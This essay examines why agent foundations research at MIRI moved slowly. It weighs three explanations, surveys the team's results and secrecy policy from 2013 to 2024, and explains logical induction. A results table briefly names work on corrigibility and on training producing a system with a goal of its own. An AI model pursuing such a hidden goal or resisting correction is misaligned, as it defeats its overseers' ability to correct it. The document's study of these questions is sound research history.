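# Why agent foundations research moved slowly: a test of three explanations

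## Agent foundations and three explanations of its slow progress

Agent foundations research seeks a general theory of agents, one that explains what it means for something to have beliefs, weigh its options and pursue a goal when it is part of the world it acts on. Researchers in the field work mostly with mathematics and philosophy, and most of them came to it through AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue ends that people would endorse. The field's main home was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that dates back to 2000. A note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) explains that MIRI gave the field its name in 2016 to distinguish it from a second research agenda. MIRI eliminated its agent foundations team in 2024, while the field's central questions were still open. Abram Demski, a member of the team, reported its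 elimination in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024).

### What the field studies

Most of the work falls under embedded agency, logical uncertainty and decision theory.

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world and made of the same stuff. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the idea through two characters. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the screen, and he can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside her game, so her own choices are part of the environment she has to reason about, and no model that fits in her head can be a full copy of it. Existing theory describes Alexei well but has no comparable model of Emmy. Its best-known product is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones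 more weight and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Logical uncertainty is doubt about something that logic has already settled. For example, a person with ten seconds to decide whether 3,599 is prime might say "probably" and accept a small bet on it, even though 3,599 is 59 times 61 and therefore not prime. Standard probability theory doesn't help this person, because it assumes a reasoner with unlimited time to think and so assigns every logical truth a probability of one.

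Decision theory studies what makes a choice rational. On a rainy election day, a voter may think her one vote will hardly matter, but she knows that thousands of people who share her views see the same rain and are reasoning the same way. Should she choose as if she were deciding only for herself, or for all of them? The problem is starker for machines, because two robots that run the same program and have had the same experiences cannot choose differently.

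### Why its founders thought alignment needed it

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the original case in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, starting from the limits of testing. A search algorithm meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, had instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features the designers thought relevant would not have revealed that solution. A system smarter than its makers would find stranger shortcuts, and at higher stakes, so good behaviour in tests could not justify trust. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding of exactly what problem the system has to solve and exactly why this particular system solves it. The second part had to wait for real systems, but they argued that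 the first was a theoretical question people could work on at once.

Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could build the full tree, but programmers could now see what their shortcuts were approximating. The analogy assumes a good deal, because Shannon started from the complete rules of chess and nobody has an equivalent set of rules for agency.

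Demski and Garrabrant later made a looser claim. They worried that the basic concepts in use, such as an agent that stands outside its environment, break down in realistic settings, and that developers would build powerful systems while still thinking in those terms. They did not directly link any research problem to a particular accident, or expect future systems to fail because they were "bad at counterfactuals". They compared their research to science and most other alignment work to engineering. They also conceded that evolution had produced human brains by brute search, without any such conceptual understanding.

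In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein chose problems partly because they were "uncrowded", meaning that few other researchers were working on them. They called program verification (proving mathematically that software does what it should) absolutely crucial, but left it out mainly because an active community was already working on it. If research on the chosen problems then moved slowly, the shortage of researchers may be the cause, or other researchers may have stayed away because they saw no way to approach them.

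### The contrast with interpretability

A parent discipline is an established field from which a new one takes its methods, trained people, venues, standards of proof and jobs. Machine learning was the parent discipline of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations go on inside a neural network. According to Wiegreffe's (2024) timeline, interpretability research took off within deep learning, language processing and computer vision between 2015 and 2017, and Chris Olah's team first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" in March 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe the people who took up the new label as a separate movement that formed alongside the existing interpretability researchers in language processing. But both groups studied networks that machine learning had produced, used its software, and could present their results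 at its conferences. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a third workshop at a major machine-learning conference and put attendance at the second, in 2025, at over 600. A machine-learning journal also published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a list of problems the field had yet to solve.

Agent foundations researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Dovetail, a research group in the field, defines the term on its page *Pre-paradigmatic* to mean that researchers roughly agree on which phenomena need explaining but have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, denies that the term fits interpretability.

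Six hundred people at a workshop are evidence that interpretability has grown, but growth is easier to achieve than answers. Sharkey himself thinks the current wave of interpretability has entered a crisis. A parent discipline can also pass on its problems. In a comment on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai regrets that interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience, where researchers have found it very hard to explain brains. The comparison gives a reason to ask whether a parent discipline speeds up research, but it cannot settle the question.

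### Three mechanisms

According to the parent-discipline explanation, how fast a new field progresses depends mainly on how much it can borrow from a mature one, and agent foundations could borrow too little. Without established methods, each researcher spends years inventing tools before using them. Few outsiders have the training to referee the results. Students who like the subject leave because no department would hire them to work on it.

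Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott (2023), in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, come close to this view. MacDermott asks whether the field should keep its idiosyncratic form or become more like an ordinary academic one. Gietelink Oldenziel complains that talented young people in alignment waste much of their effort redoing existing work, and remarks that academics take up a problem only if they think their existing methods will work on it. MacDermott proposes sending junior people who know the alignment literature to assist senior scientists in fields such as information theory, so that they can look for a connection together. The three discuss how to strengthen the field, but none argues that the lack of a parent discipline made it slow. The parent-discipline explanation is therefore a hypothesis built from their observations.

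The second explanation is that the field had no empirical feedback. It depends on the difference between checking correctness and checking relevance. A correctness check tests whether a result follows from its assumptions. A relevance check tests whether a definition or theorem captures the real thing it is supposed to describe. A clinic can calculate a patient's body mass index correctly and still be wrong to treat the number as a measure of health. Agent foundations has plenty of correctness checks, because it has proofs. For example, mathematicians can prove that, under certain assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is itself uncomputable and stands outside the environments it considers, so the theorem doesn't cover Emmy's situation.

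In that case the mismatch is visible on paper. Often it will not be, and then researchers can go on proving valid theorems from a poor definition for years with no reason to give it up. Two groups with rival definitions have no way to settle which is better. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, accepts the absence of experiments but denies that it is a handicap. He writes that powerful agents do not exist yet, that current models do not show the behaviour he wants to understand, and that what researchers lack is an understanding of facts they already have. He points to Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation without running experiments. An anonymous commenter replied that experiments are what show whether a piece of mathematics corresponds to anything, that people remember the elegant theories that turned out useful and forget the rest, and that a theory of agency can be tested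 on humans and present-day AI systems. Altair's defence is stronger on whether the mathematics is correct than on whether it is relevant. He says himself that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones, and they cannot settle that by proof.

The third explanation is intrinsic difficulty, meaning that the questions themselves are hard enough to slow progress even with a mature parent discipline, good feedback and ample staff. An agent that reasons about itself runs into self-reference, which has repeatedly broken otherwise sound formal systems. Demski and Garrabrant also argue that their four groups of problems (decision theory, models of a world larger than the agent, trustworthy successors, and parts that do not work against the whole) are really one problem seen from different sides. If so, a solution to one part may fail when combined with the next,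 and partial results do not add up the way they do in a field with separable questions.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations imply different outcomes when circumstances change. "Progress" in this table means progress on the central questions, not the number of papers.

| Situation | No parent discipline | No empirical feedback | Intrinsic difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A problem has an old field behind it | Faster progress than on problems without one | No faster, unless the old field can check relevance | Slow as well, with the old field stuck at the same points |
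| Feedback is added | Little change while methods and trained people are still lacking | Clear acceleration, as researchers drop poor definitions sooner | Some wrong ideas die early, but the central questions stay open |
| People inside an established field take up the same questions | Faster progress, because they bring tools, students and referees | Better proofs, but the same disputes over definitions | Answers to simplified versions, then a halt at the same obstacles |
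| More researchers are added, with nothing else changed | Modest gains, since each newcomer must still build the tools | More theorems and more rival definitions, little convergence | Small gains for each added person |

The first and third rows best test the parent-discipline explanation, because only that explanation predicts a speed-up there. The second row does the same for the feedback explanation. The last row does little to distinguish the three explanations, since they all predict disappointing returns from extra staff, but a large gain would count against all of them.

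Intrinsic difficulty is hard to test because it mostly predicts that help will not lead to progress, which is also what we would expect if the help was too little or came too late. It gains real support only from cases where capable people had methods, time and feedback and still got stuck. The first row is also biased, because old fields tend to form around questions that someone managed to answer. A problem with an established field behind it may therefore have been easier from the start.

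### Rival factors

Progress may also have been slow simply because few people worked on the problems. MacDermott thinks a theory of agency may be within reach because so few person-hours have gone into the search, and says he has seen little evidence that it is impossible. According to MIRI (2024), the organisation spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, only part of it on agent foundations. A fair comparison would therefore use results per researcher-year (one researcher working full time for one year) rather than per decade.

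Secrecy can make research look slower than it is. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI put much of its effort into an engineering-heavy programme that it mostly did not publish, so a sparse public record from those years is weak evidence of how fast agent foundations research moved.

The founders may also have chosen the wrong problems. The commenter who answered Altair raised the possibility that computation is a rare case of an intuitive idea with a clean formal theory, and that agency has no such theory. Researchers looking for one would then make no progress, however many tools, tests and colleagues they had, and to outsiders the problem would simply look intrinsically difficult.

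Research can also be slow relative to a deadline. MIRI wrote in 2024 that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". The deadline here is the expected arrival of dangerous AI. A theory that takes forty years to mature may be progressing well by the standards of mathematics and still come decades too late. MIRI's statement covers all alignment research, so it does not show that agent foundations was slower than the rest.

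The three explanations can also all be true and reinforce one another. Hard problems discourage academics from entering, which leaves a field without the people who might build a discipline. An established discipline often brings its own ways of checking relevance, so a field that gains a parent discipline may also gain feedback. Interpretability got both from machine learning, which supplied trained people, conferences, and neural networks on which a researcher can test a guess the same afternoon. Its growth therefore fits the parent-discipline explanation and the feedback explanation equally well. Separating the two explanations requires cases that have only a parent discipline or only feedback. Decision theory is one such case, because philosophers have worked on it for half a century but it has very few experiments.

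## What the research produced and what MIRI gave up, 2013 to 2024

This section starts with the published record because those cases matter only if agent foundations did move slowly. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) lists what MIRI then regarded as its conceptual progress. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (Gillen) gives a later list on behalf of a group that includes Demski and Garrabrant. Most results in the table appear on at least one of these lists. The spending figures come from MIRI, cover the whole organisation and go back to 2019. MIRI spent least in 2022.

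| Year | Result | What it offers | MIRI's total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Probabilistic logic from MIRI's first workshop | A partial way around Alfred Tarski's proof that a formal language cannot define its own truth | – |
| 2013 | Tiling agents | Conditions under which an agent can approve a successor that reasons as it does | – |
| 2013 | Robust cooperation | Programs that cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma by proving facts about each other's code | – |
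| 2015 | Corrigibility | A formal statement of the problem of building an agent that lets its makers correct it | – |
| 2015 | Reflective oracles | An idealised device for reasoning about agents as powerful as oneself | – |
| 2016 | Logical induction | A procedure for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proves them | – |
| 2017 | Functional decision theory | A rule for choosing as if one settled the output of every copy of one's decision procedure | – |
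| 2018 | Embedded Agency | A map of open problems about agents that are part of their world | – |
| 2019 | Risks from learned optimization | An analysis of how training can produce a system with a goal of its own | $5.4m to $7.7m |
| 2020 | Cartesian frames | A model in which the line between agent and environment depends on how one divides up the situation | $7.7m |
| 2020 | Infra-Bayesianism | A theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world | $7.7m |
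| 2021 | Finite factored sets | A way to infer the order of events from statistical patterns | $5.4m to $7.7m |
| 2021 | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | An extension of infra-Bayesianism to agents inside the physical world | $5.4m to $7.7m |
| 2024 | Linear infra-Bayesian bandits | Performance guarantees for such an agent when it chooses repeatedly among uncertain options | $5.6m (projected) |

### Slow by what measure

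Fourteen results in twelve years is a respectable output for a team that, by Garrabrant's estimate, averaged about four publicly visible researchers. The complaint about pace is that these results have not answered the team's original questions. The tiling problem, for example, is to determine when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe. MIRI had its first results on this in 2013. In 2018 Soares wrote that he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original version and that a paper would follow soon, "Or, at least, eventually." In 2024 Demski still described tiling as his main research programme, and said the work consisted mostly of finding the conditions under which one intelligence can trust another. A May 2025 post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field publishes, is titled *Working through a small tiling result*. The problem may have stayed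 open because people kept finding richer versions of it, but the basic question still has no accepted answer.

MIRI's leaders judged progress against the deadline, which was a harsher standard. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that the field, including MIRI's own work, had made little progress "relative to what's required".

Soares had proposed a gentler standard in 2018. He called the aim of the research "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but doesn't confuse an ordinary student today, because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. A few years before 2018, nobody could write down a theory of how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical facts, and logical induction now provided one. Soares therefore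 counted it as progress and did not mind that machine-learning researchers had no use for it.

Outsiders can't easily apply this standard. Soares, the head of MIRI, wrote that people had to judge the deconfusion mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. He in effect acknowledged that the field had few relevance checks. A researcher may feel less confused because they have found the right concept or because they have got used to the wrong one.

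Some people close to the work disagree that it was slow. A MIRI employee, answering questions on a public forum about what the organisation's money had bought, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". The employee wrote that the team had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to wider discussions of agency in AI. This was a personal opinion, given without examples. It is also a judgment about influence, and researchers can adopt a team's vocabulary and list of problems while those problems remain unsolved.

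A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried to develop an original approach to alignment. Many of them shared the same background assumptions, so the commenter considered their failure weak evidence of anything. The commenter also argued that conceptual progress tends to be invisible from outside until it suddenly succeeds, as it did for Einstein and Darwin. The first point agrees with MacDermott's remark that few person-hours have gone into the search. The second is weaker, because research at a dead end would also show no visible progress.

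### Three generations of researchers

The team that left MIRI in 2024 was different from the one that started the work. Garrabrant divides MIRI's research on agency into an Eliezer era (2001 to 2013, after co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky), a Benya era (2014 to 2016, after Benya Fallenstein), and a Scott era (from 2017, after himself). He writes that almost all the people changed at each transition. The emphasis also changed, from agents that reason about themselves in 2014 to embedded agency, and then to abstraction, the question of how an agent can think about a large world in simplified terms.

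Turnover on that scale hurts a small field. When a physicist leaves a university, the department can hire from a pool of people who learned the same material from the same textbooks. MIRI had no such pool, so if the parent-discipline explanation is right, each new group would have spent much of its time learning or rebuilding what the last one knew.

Garrabrant is more hopeful. He thinks all three groups were studying the same thing, and that they converged on it because agency is a natural topic, not because one group passed its ideas to the next. If he is right, that counts against the suspicion that the founders picked a question with no answer. But the newcomers had generally read the same essays and joined the same organisation, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

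John Wentworth, who works on similar problems outside MIRI, doubts that MIRI had the same target throughout. He accepts that a vision of a general theory lay behind all three eras, but says that developing it was not the main objective for most of MIRI's history. Yudkowsky's early essays, for example, were mostly about how people can think better. If he is right, researchers have spent less time on the central question than the dates suggest, and the lack of an answer is less discouraging. Garrabrant replied that Wentworth should take MIRI's record at least as seriously as if MIRI had spent half as long on Wentworth's own project, and that halving the time was not a large adjustment.

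### From open mathematics to closed engineering

Until 2013, MIRI combined research with rationality training and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. That year it decided to do only research, centred on mathematics (MIRI, 2013). One reason was that mathematics could get academic "traction", because a mathematician with the right background could quickly grasp a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. Within hours of posting one draft result, MIRI had a comment from Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist. Workshops cost only about $5,000 each, and the first, with four participants, had produced the probabilistic logic at the top of the table. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) gave the work on tiling agents and robust cooperation as examples of the new research. MIRI (2014) planned to cut outreach further and put more into its technical agenda.

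MIRI was in effect trying to use mathematics as a parent discipline, but it got little from it. Five years later, Gowers's comment had not led to a stream of recruits, and Soares wrote that the organisation had only known how to speed up its research with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". He complained that AI had no venue for papers whose contribution was to make readers less confused, and that people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood their purpose.

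This fits the parent-discipline explanation, but the 2013 strategy also contains a rival explanation. MIRI divided its open problems into mathematical ones, which it could state precisely, and philosophical ones, which it could not yet state. It hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones, as Shannon had done for information. Researchers could make progress only on problems that had already been turned into mathematics. If the most important ones had not, mathematicians had little to work on, however welcoming their discipline might have been.

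MIRI's emphasis shifted again in 2017, when it announced that it was exploring new research directions while continuing to work on agent foundations (MIRI 2017). It later called 2017 a "big transitional year" in which it took on projects that relied much more on programming. It also hired Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer. According to MIRI's later chronology, this engineering-heavy work was its primary focus until 2020.

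In the 2017 programme, Soares and his colleagues wanted to find a foundation for AI that was as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers step by step to reduce a system's errors, and the result is hard for anyone to interpret. The team wrote software to test their intuitions and planned to revise it rapidly. Soares described the work as closely connected to agent foundations and thought it gave clearer signs of where to go next. He also believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could now speed it up. Shlegeris, in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, described his own part in the unpublished research as a mix of mathematics and implementation.

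Agent foundations research also continued, but with less public output. In its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI called some recent public results in the field "relatively small" compared with two papers it expected to publish. It had planned to hire ten research staff over 2018 and 2019 and had added two by then.

In 2018 MIRI also made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results stayed inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them. Soares justified this partly by saying that explaining half-formed ideas, which few outsiders wanted, took time away from having better ones. He also said that an insight into how to make AI safe might help someone make it more powerful, and that researchers who worried about this held back from whole areas of thought. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. Soares expected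 the policy to speed up research considerably.

He also expected substantial costs. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and judge their ability, donors would see less of what they were paying for, and researchers elsewhere could offer less criticism. A parent discipline supplies much the same help with recruitment, evaluation and criticism, so from 2018 part of the field's isolation was a choice.

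Demski worked under the policy and came to the opposite view of its effects. In his account of leaving, he wrote that secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets. He also found it hard to see how the work was supposed to help anyone. People at MIRI had a general idea that something would happen if they found a good enough result, but he never learned what. Both men were reporting impressions, and nobody ran the same research in public for comparison. The policy also left the table incomplete, which matters more for judging the field's speed. MIRI (2020) stated that most of its work outside the 2017 programme was also private by default, and that the public part was unrepresentative of the whole.

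### What had "largely failed" in 2020

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the 2017 programme but said it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later it published a statement by Soares that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some of its staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new experiments.

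Soares was referring to the attempt to build an alternative to gradient descent, but readers have often mistaken his statement for MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. The same update presented Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, both agent foundations research, as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year, and Demski picked out one of his own arguments as a "large-ish decision theory result". When a forum user read the statement as the end of agent foundations at MIRI, an employee replied that the organisation was scaling back the 2017 programme and still pursuing the older questions. The confusion is understandable, since Soares had described the two lines of work as closely connected.

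Soares said he did not know why the project had failed. He named mistakes in his team's execution, the inherent difficulty of the domain, and flaws in the underlying theory as possible causes. Inherent difficulty is the third explanation under test here, applied to a neighbouring project. The feedback explanation would lead one to expect a flawed theory if the researchers had no good way to discover the flaw earlier. Execution mistakes can happen in any field, although a team with experienced outside colleagues might catch more of them. Soares did not mention the lack of a parent discipline. Many at MIRI, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory, which suggests that three years of work had not settled whether it was sound, even for the people who did the work.

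### The 2017 programme as evidence

The programme looks at first like a test of the feedback explanation. MIRI added engineers, software and rapid trials to research that had been almost entirely theoretical. If a lack of feedback had been slowing the work, progress should have sped up, but the project stalled.

A running program can show that an algorithm behaves as its designer intended. To check the algorithm's relevance, however, researchers need a real mind or a powerful AI system to compare it with, so they can see whether it captures what matters about a mind. Soares had said of this research programme that demonstrations gave only weak support to claims of deconfusion. The researchers got more feedback than before, but probably not much that showed whether their concepts were right.

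The feedback MIRI's researchers had may have helped them to stop. MIRI wrote in 2020 that researchers who had moved to the countryside during the pandemic were working with shorter feedback cycles and more decisive experiments, and that their biggest change of direction had been away from the 2017 programme. The intrinsic difficulty and feedback explanations both predict that researchers will drop wrong ideas sooner when feedback improves. They differ on what happens next, since intrinsic difficulty predicts that the central questions will stay open and the feedback explanation predicts that better ideas will follow. MIRI did not continue this line of work long enough to find out whether better ideas would follow.

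The parent-discipline explanation accounts for the failure well. Machine learning had tools, trained people and working systems, but the programme set out to avoid its central method. The researchers did borrow from another established field. They wrote much of their code in Haskell and often thought about it through type theory, a branch of logic that programmers use to rule out certain errors. That field could help them write correct programs, but it had no established results on how to build a general learning system that people can understand.

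Secrecy weakens all of these readings. Outsiders cannot examine the experiments to see whether the theory was wrong or the code was bad, and the researchers had fewer people to catch either problem. The employee who praised the agent foundations team said that a research push, which the employee dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This was probably the last phase of the 2017 programme. If so, the programme left no major unpublished results, though an insider's summary is much weaker evidence than the work itself would be.

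The programme also aimed to replace gradient descent, which thousands of researchers had spent decades making work at scale. A small team's failure to do that in about three years is weak evidence about whether a theory of agency is possible. It does show that engineers and software were not enough to rescue MIRI's approach, but MIRI changed too many things at once for the result to separate the three explanations.

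### The team's last years

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for more promising plans and wrote up its view of the risks. It gave smaller-scale support to agent foundations and to what remained of the 2017 programme. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. If those years produced few new results, we could therefore infer little from that about how the field responds to investment.

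In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, which continued as its third priority. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the release of the more capable language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some of them even more pessimistic. But politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI began to argue for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

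Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a note to the strategy update. She agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the long term. She wanted MIRI to have more empirical researchers and to use its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards, which would have kept that expertise in use on more practical questions.

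MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter*, published on 14 June, announced that the team would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced that this type of work would yield significant results in time. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it run independently under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. The newsletter praised the team's "stellar work". Demski wrote that the decision process, and then the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

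A newsletter reader asked why MIRI, which had campaigned for a pause, would drop research that the pause was supposed to make time for. A staff member answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations. So the shortage of time was not the whole reason. According to a note in the 2024 strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky had concluded that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human cognition. Both had worked on the problem for years, and their conclusion reflects a very strong belief in its intrinsic difficulty. But it is testimony, based on their experience of one small organisation and its methods.

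Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. The commenter thought working separately would be healthier for the team than staying in an organisation that had no hope in the team's work.

### Short deadlines and long research

Soares wrote in 2020 that alignment researchers work against a deadline, so they do better to abandon a project that is going too slowly and look for one that might finish in time. MIRI's leaders applied similar reasoning to agent foundations in 2024. By then their forecasts had become urgent. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people across a wide range of tasks, would arrive in nine years.

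An organisation that reasons this way can give up on research whose pace has never changed. MIRI's retreat is therefore evidence about its forecasts as well as the research, and should count for less than a failure by the field's own standards.

A short deadline also may not justify abandoning long research. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that human researchers may not need to finish the work themselves. If AI systems become able to do research before the danger arrives, people could direct them to continue unfinished research. The better people already understand that research, the better they can choose what the systems work on and guide them. Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since work on interpreting language models might pay off in the short term anyway.

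One of his readers, Nikola Jurkovic, objected that somebody has to choose to use AI labour for the unfinished research, so a field that the leading AI companies don't respect may never get any. Wentworth answered that outsiders can use the models the companies sell access to, which are close to their best. Another reader, Lucas Teixeira, replied that the companies control the computing power and might keep most of it for their own projects if automated research expanded rapidly.

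Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepted that an unfinished paper on decision theory is better than nothing but thought short timelines cut the value of such work by roughly a factor of ten. It also takes time away from work on existing AI systems or on policy. He also asked how anyone knows that current agent foundations research is heading in the right direction, since a wrong start could mislead the AI systems that take it over. AI labour therefore does not remove the relevance problem.

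Still, Nesov's argument means that a short deadline does not necessarily make research worthless, and some of the people MIRI let go are now acting on a version of it. Gillen writes that his group joined Resolution partly to try using AI to speed up its work. He is not sure how much this will help and still expects the research to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon.

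## Logical uncertainty: a problem with established fields to draw on

Logical induction, which Soares cited in 2018 as an example of progress, was MIRI's answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. Philosophers, logicians and learning theorists had worked on parts of that problem long before MIRI did. The case therefore tests the prediction that agent foundations research goes faster on questions that an established field has already studied.

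### Why probability theory assumes perfect logic

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why a person who knows which program a computer is running can be unsure of its output. They may have missed the coin toss that decided the program's input, which they can't work out by thinking. Or they may be logically uncertain, meaning that they haven't had time to work out the answer, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even.

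Probability theory can handle uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the rule requires the person to be as sure of it as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, they must be just as sure that it isn't. The sensible answer, about one in ten, breaks the rule either way. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this difficulty by 1950.

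The rule could be relaxed to apply only after someone has proved that A implies B. The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed relaxations of this kind in 1967. But the relaxed rule gives no guidance on what to believe before the proof, which is when a probability would be useful. Someone could be certain both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1 until the program finishes.

The usual argument for the rules of probability also sets too high a standard. In the 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules by pointing out that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that a customer doesn't can get that customer to accept such bets too. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that avoiding every such loss would require logical omniscience, meaning knowledge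 of every consequence of what one already knows.

### Tools that lay to hand

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman defined what it means for probabilities on the sentences of a formal language to be coherent. Theorems get probability one and contradictions get zero, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one of them holds is the sum of their probabilities. His conditions describe the beliefs of someone with unlimited time to think. He also proposed that a reasoner who sees a general law hold in case after case should approach certainty that it always holds.

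Those conditions are hard to combine with computation. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) traces the conflict to two demands that Hilary Putnam made of any logic of induction: its language should be rich enough for science, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally by computer. In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir used arithmetic as the background language and gave every arithmetical truth a probability of one. But if a formula of arithmetic could define those probabilities, then "has probability one" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski proved impossible. No program can calculate the probabilities either. Gaifman and Snir therefore required the probabilities to be definable only for simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the arithmetic that had made the language rich.

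Learning theory had a different tool, an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It starts with every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations, gives simple ones more weight, and then shifts weight to those that predict well. Nobody can run it, but its basic method of using many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning.

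AI researchers had also studied reasoning under limits. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), trace this work to the economist Herbert Simon, who studied agents that deliberate until they find an option that meets a preset standard. Simon's idea describes many real decision-makers, but it gave no general account of how a limited agent ought to reason. Russell and his colleagues instead asked which program would perform best on a given machine. This standard is clear, but the program that meets it is usually hard to find.

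Between 2012 and 2016 a small group of researchers began to combine these ideas. In 2012 Demski published a computable procedure whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a more attractive set of probabilities in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski proved the same year that no program can even approximate it. They showed more generally that no computable method can satisfy Gaifman's requirement about general laws, avoid treating unproved sentences as settled, and meet even a weak form of coherence, so any algorithm must lack at least one of these properties.

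Coherence in the limit was also too easy to achieve to be the whole goal. A program can give every sentence a probability of zero, search through all proofs, and raise each theorem's probability to one when it finds a proof. It will eventually be right about every theorem, but it never makes a useful guess beforehand. The researchers still needed a standard for judging the probabilities a program assigns before it finds a proof.

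### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues found their standard by treating probabilities as prices. Each sentence φ has a share that pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Pₙ(φ) is the share's price on day n, so P₇(φ) = 0.75 means that on day 7 the share costs 75 cents and the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might hold every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

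The traders in this market are programs that each day produce a rule for how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. Each program must be efficient, or polynomial-time, which means that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². The rule must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price cannot cause a sudden jump in the order.

Each assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent, by simple Boolean logic, with the theorems proved so far gives a possible value for everything a trader has bought and sold. A trader *exploits* the market if, over all days and all such assignments, these values have a fixed lower limit but no upper limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if its prices meet the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

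Suppose, for example, that the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks a limited sum before the theorem prover reaches the sentence, then makes 50 cents a day forever, so this market fails the test. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose that arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent five dollars on shares that must be worth at least ten dollars.

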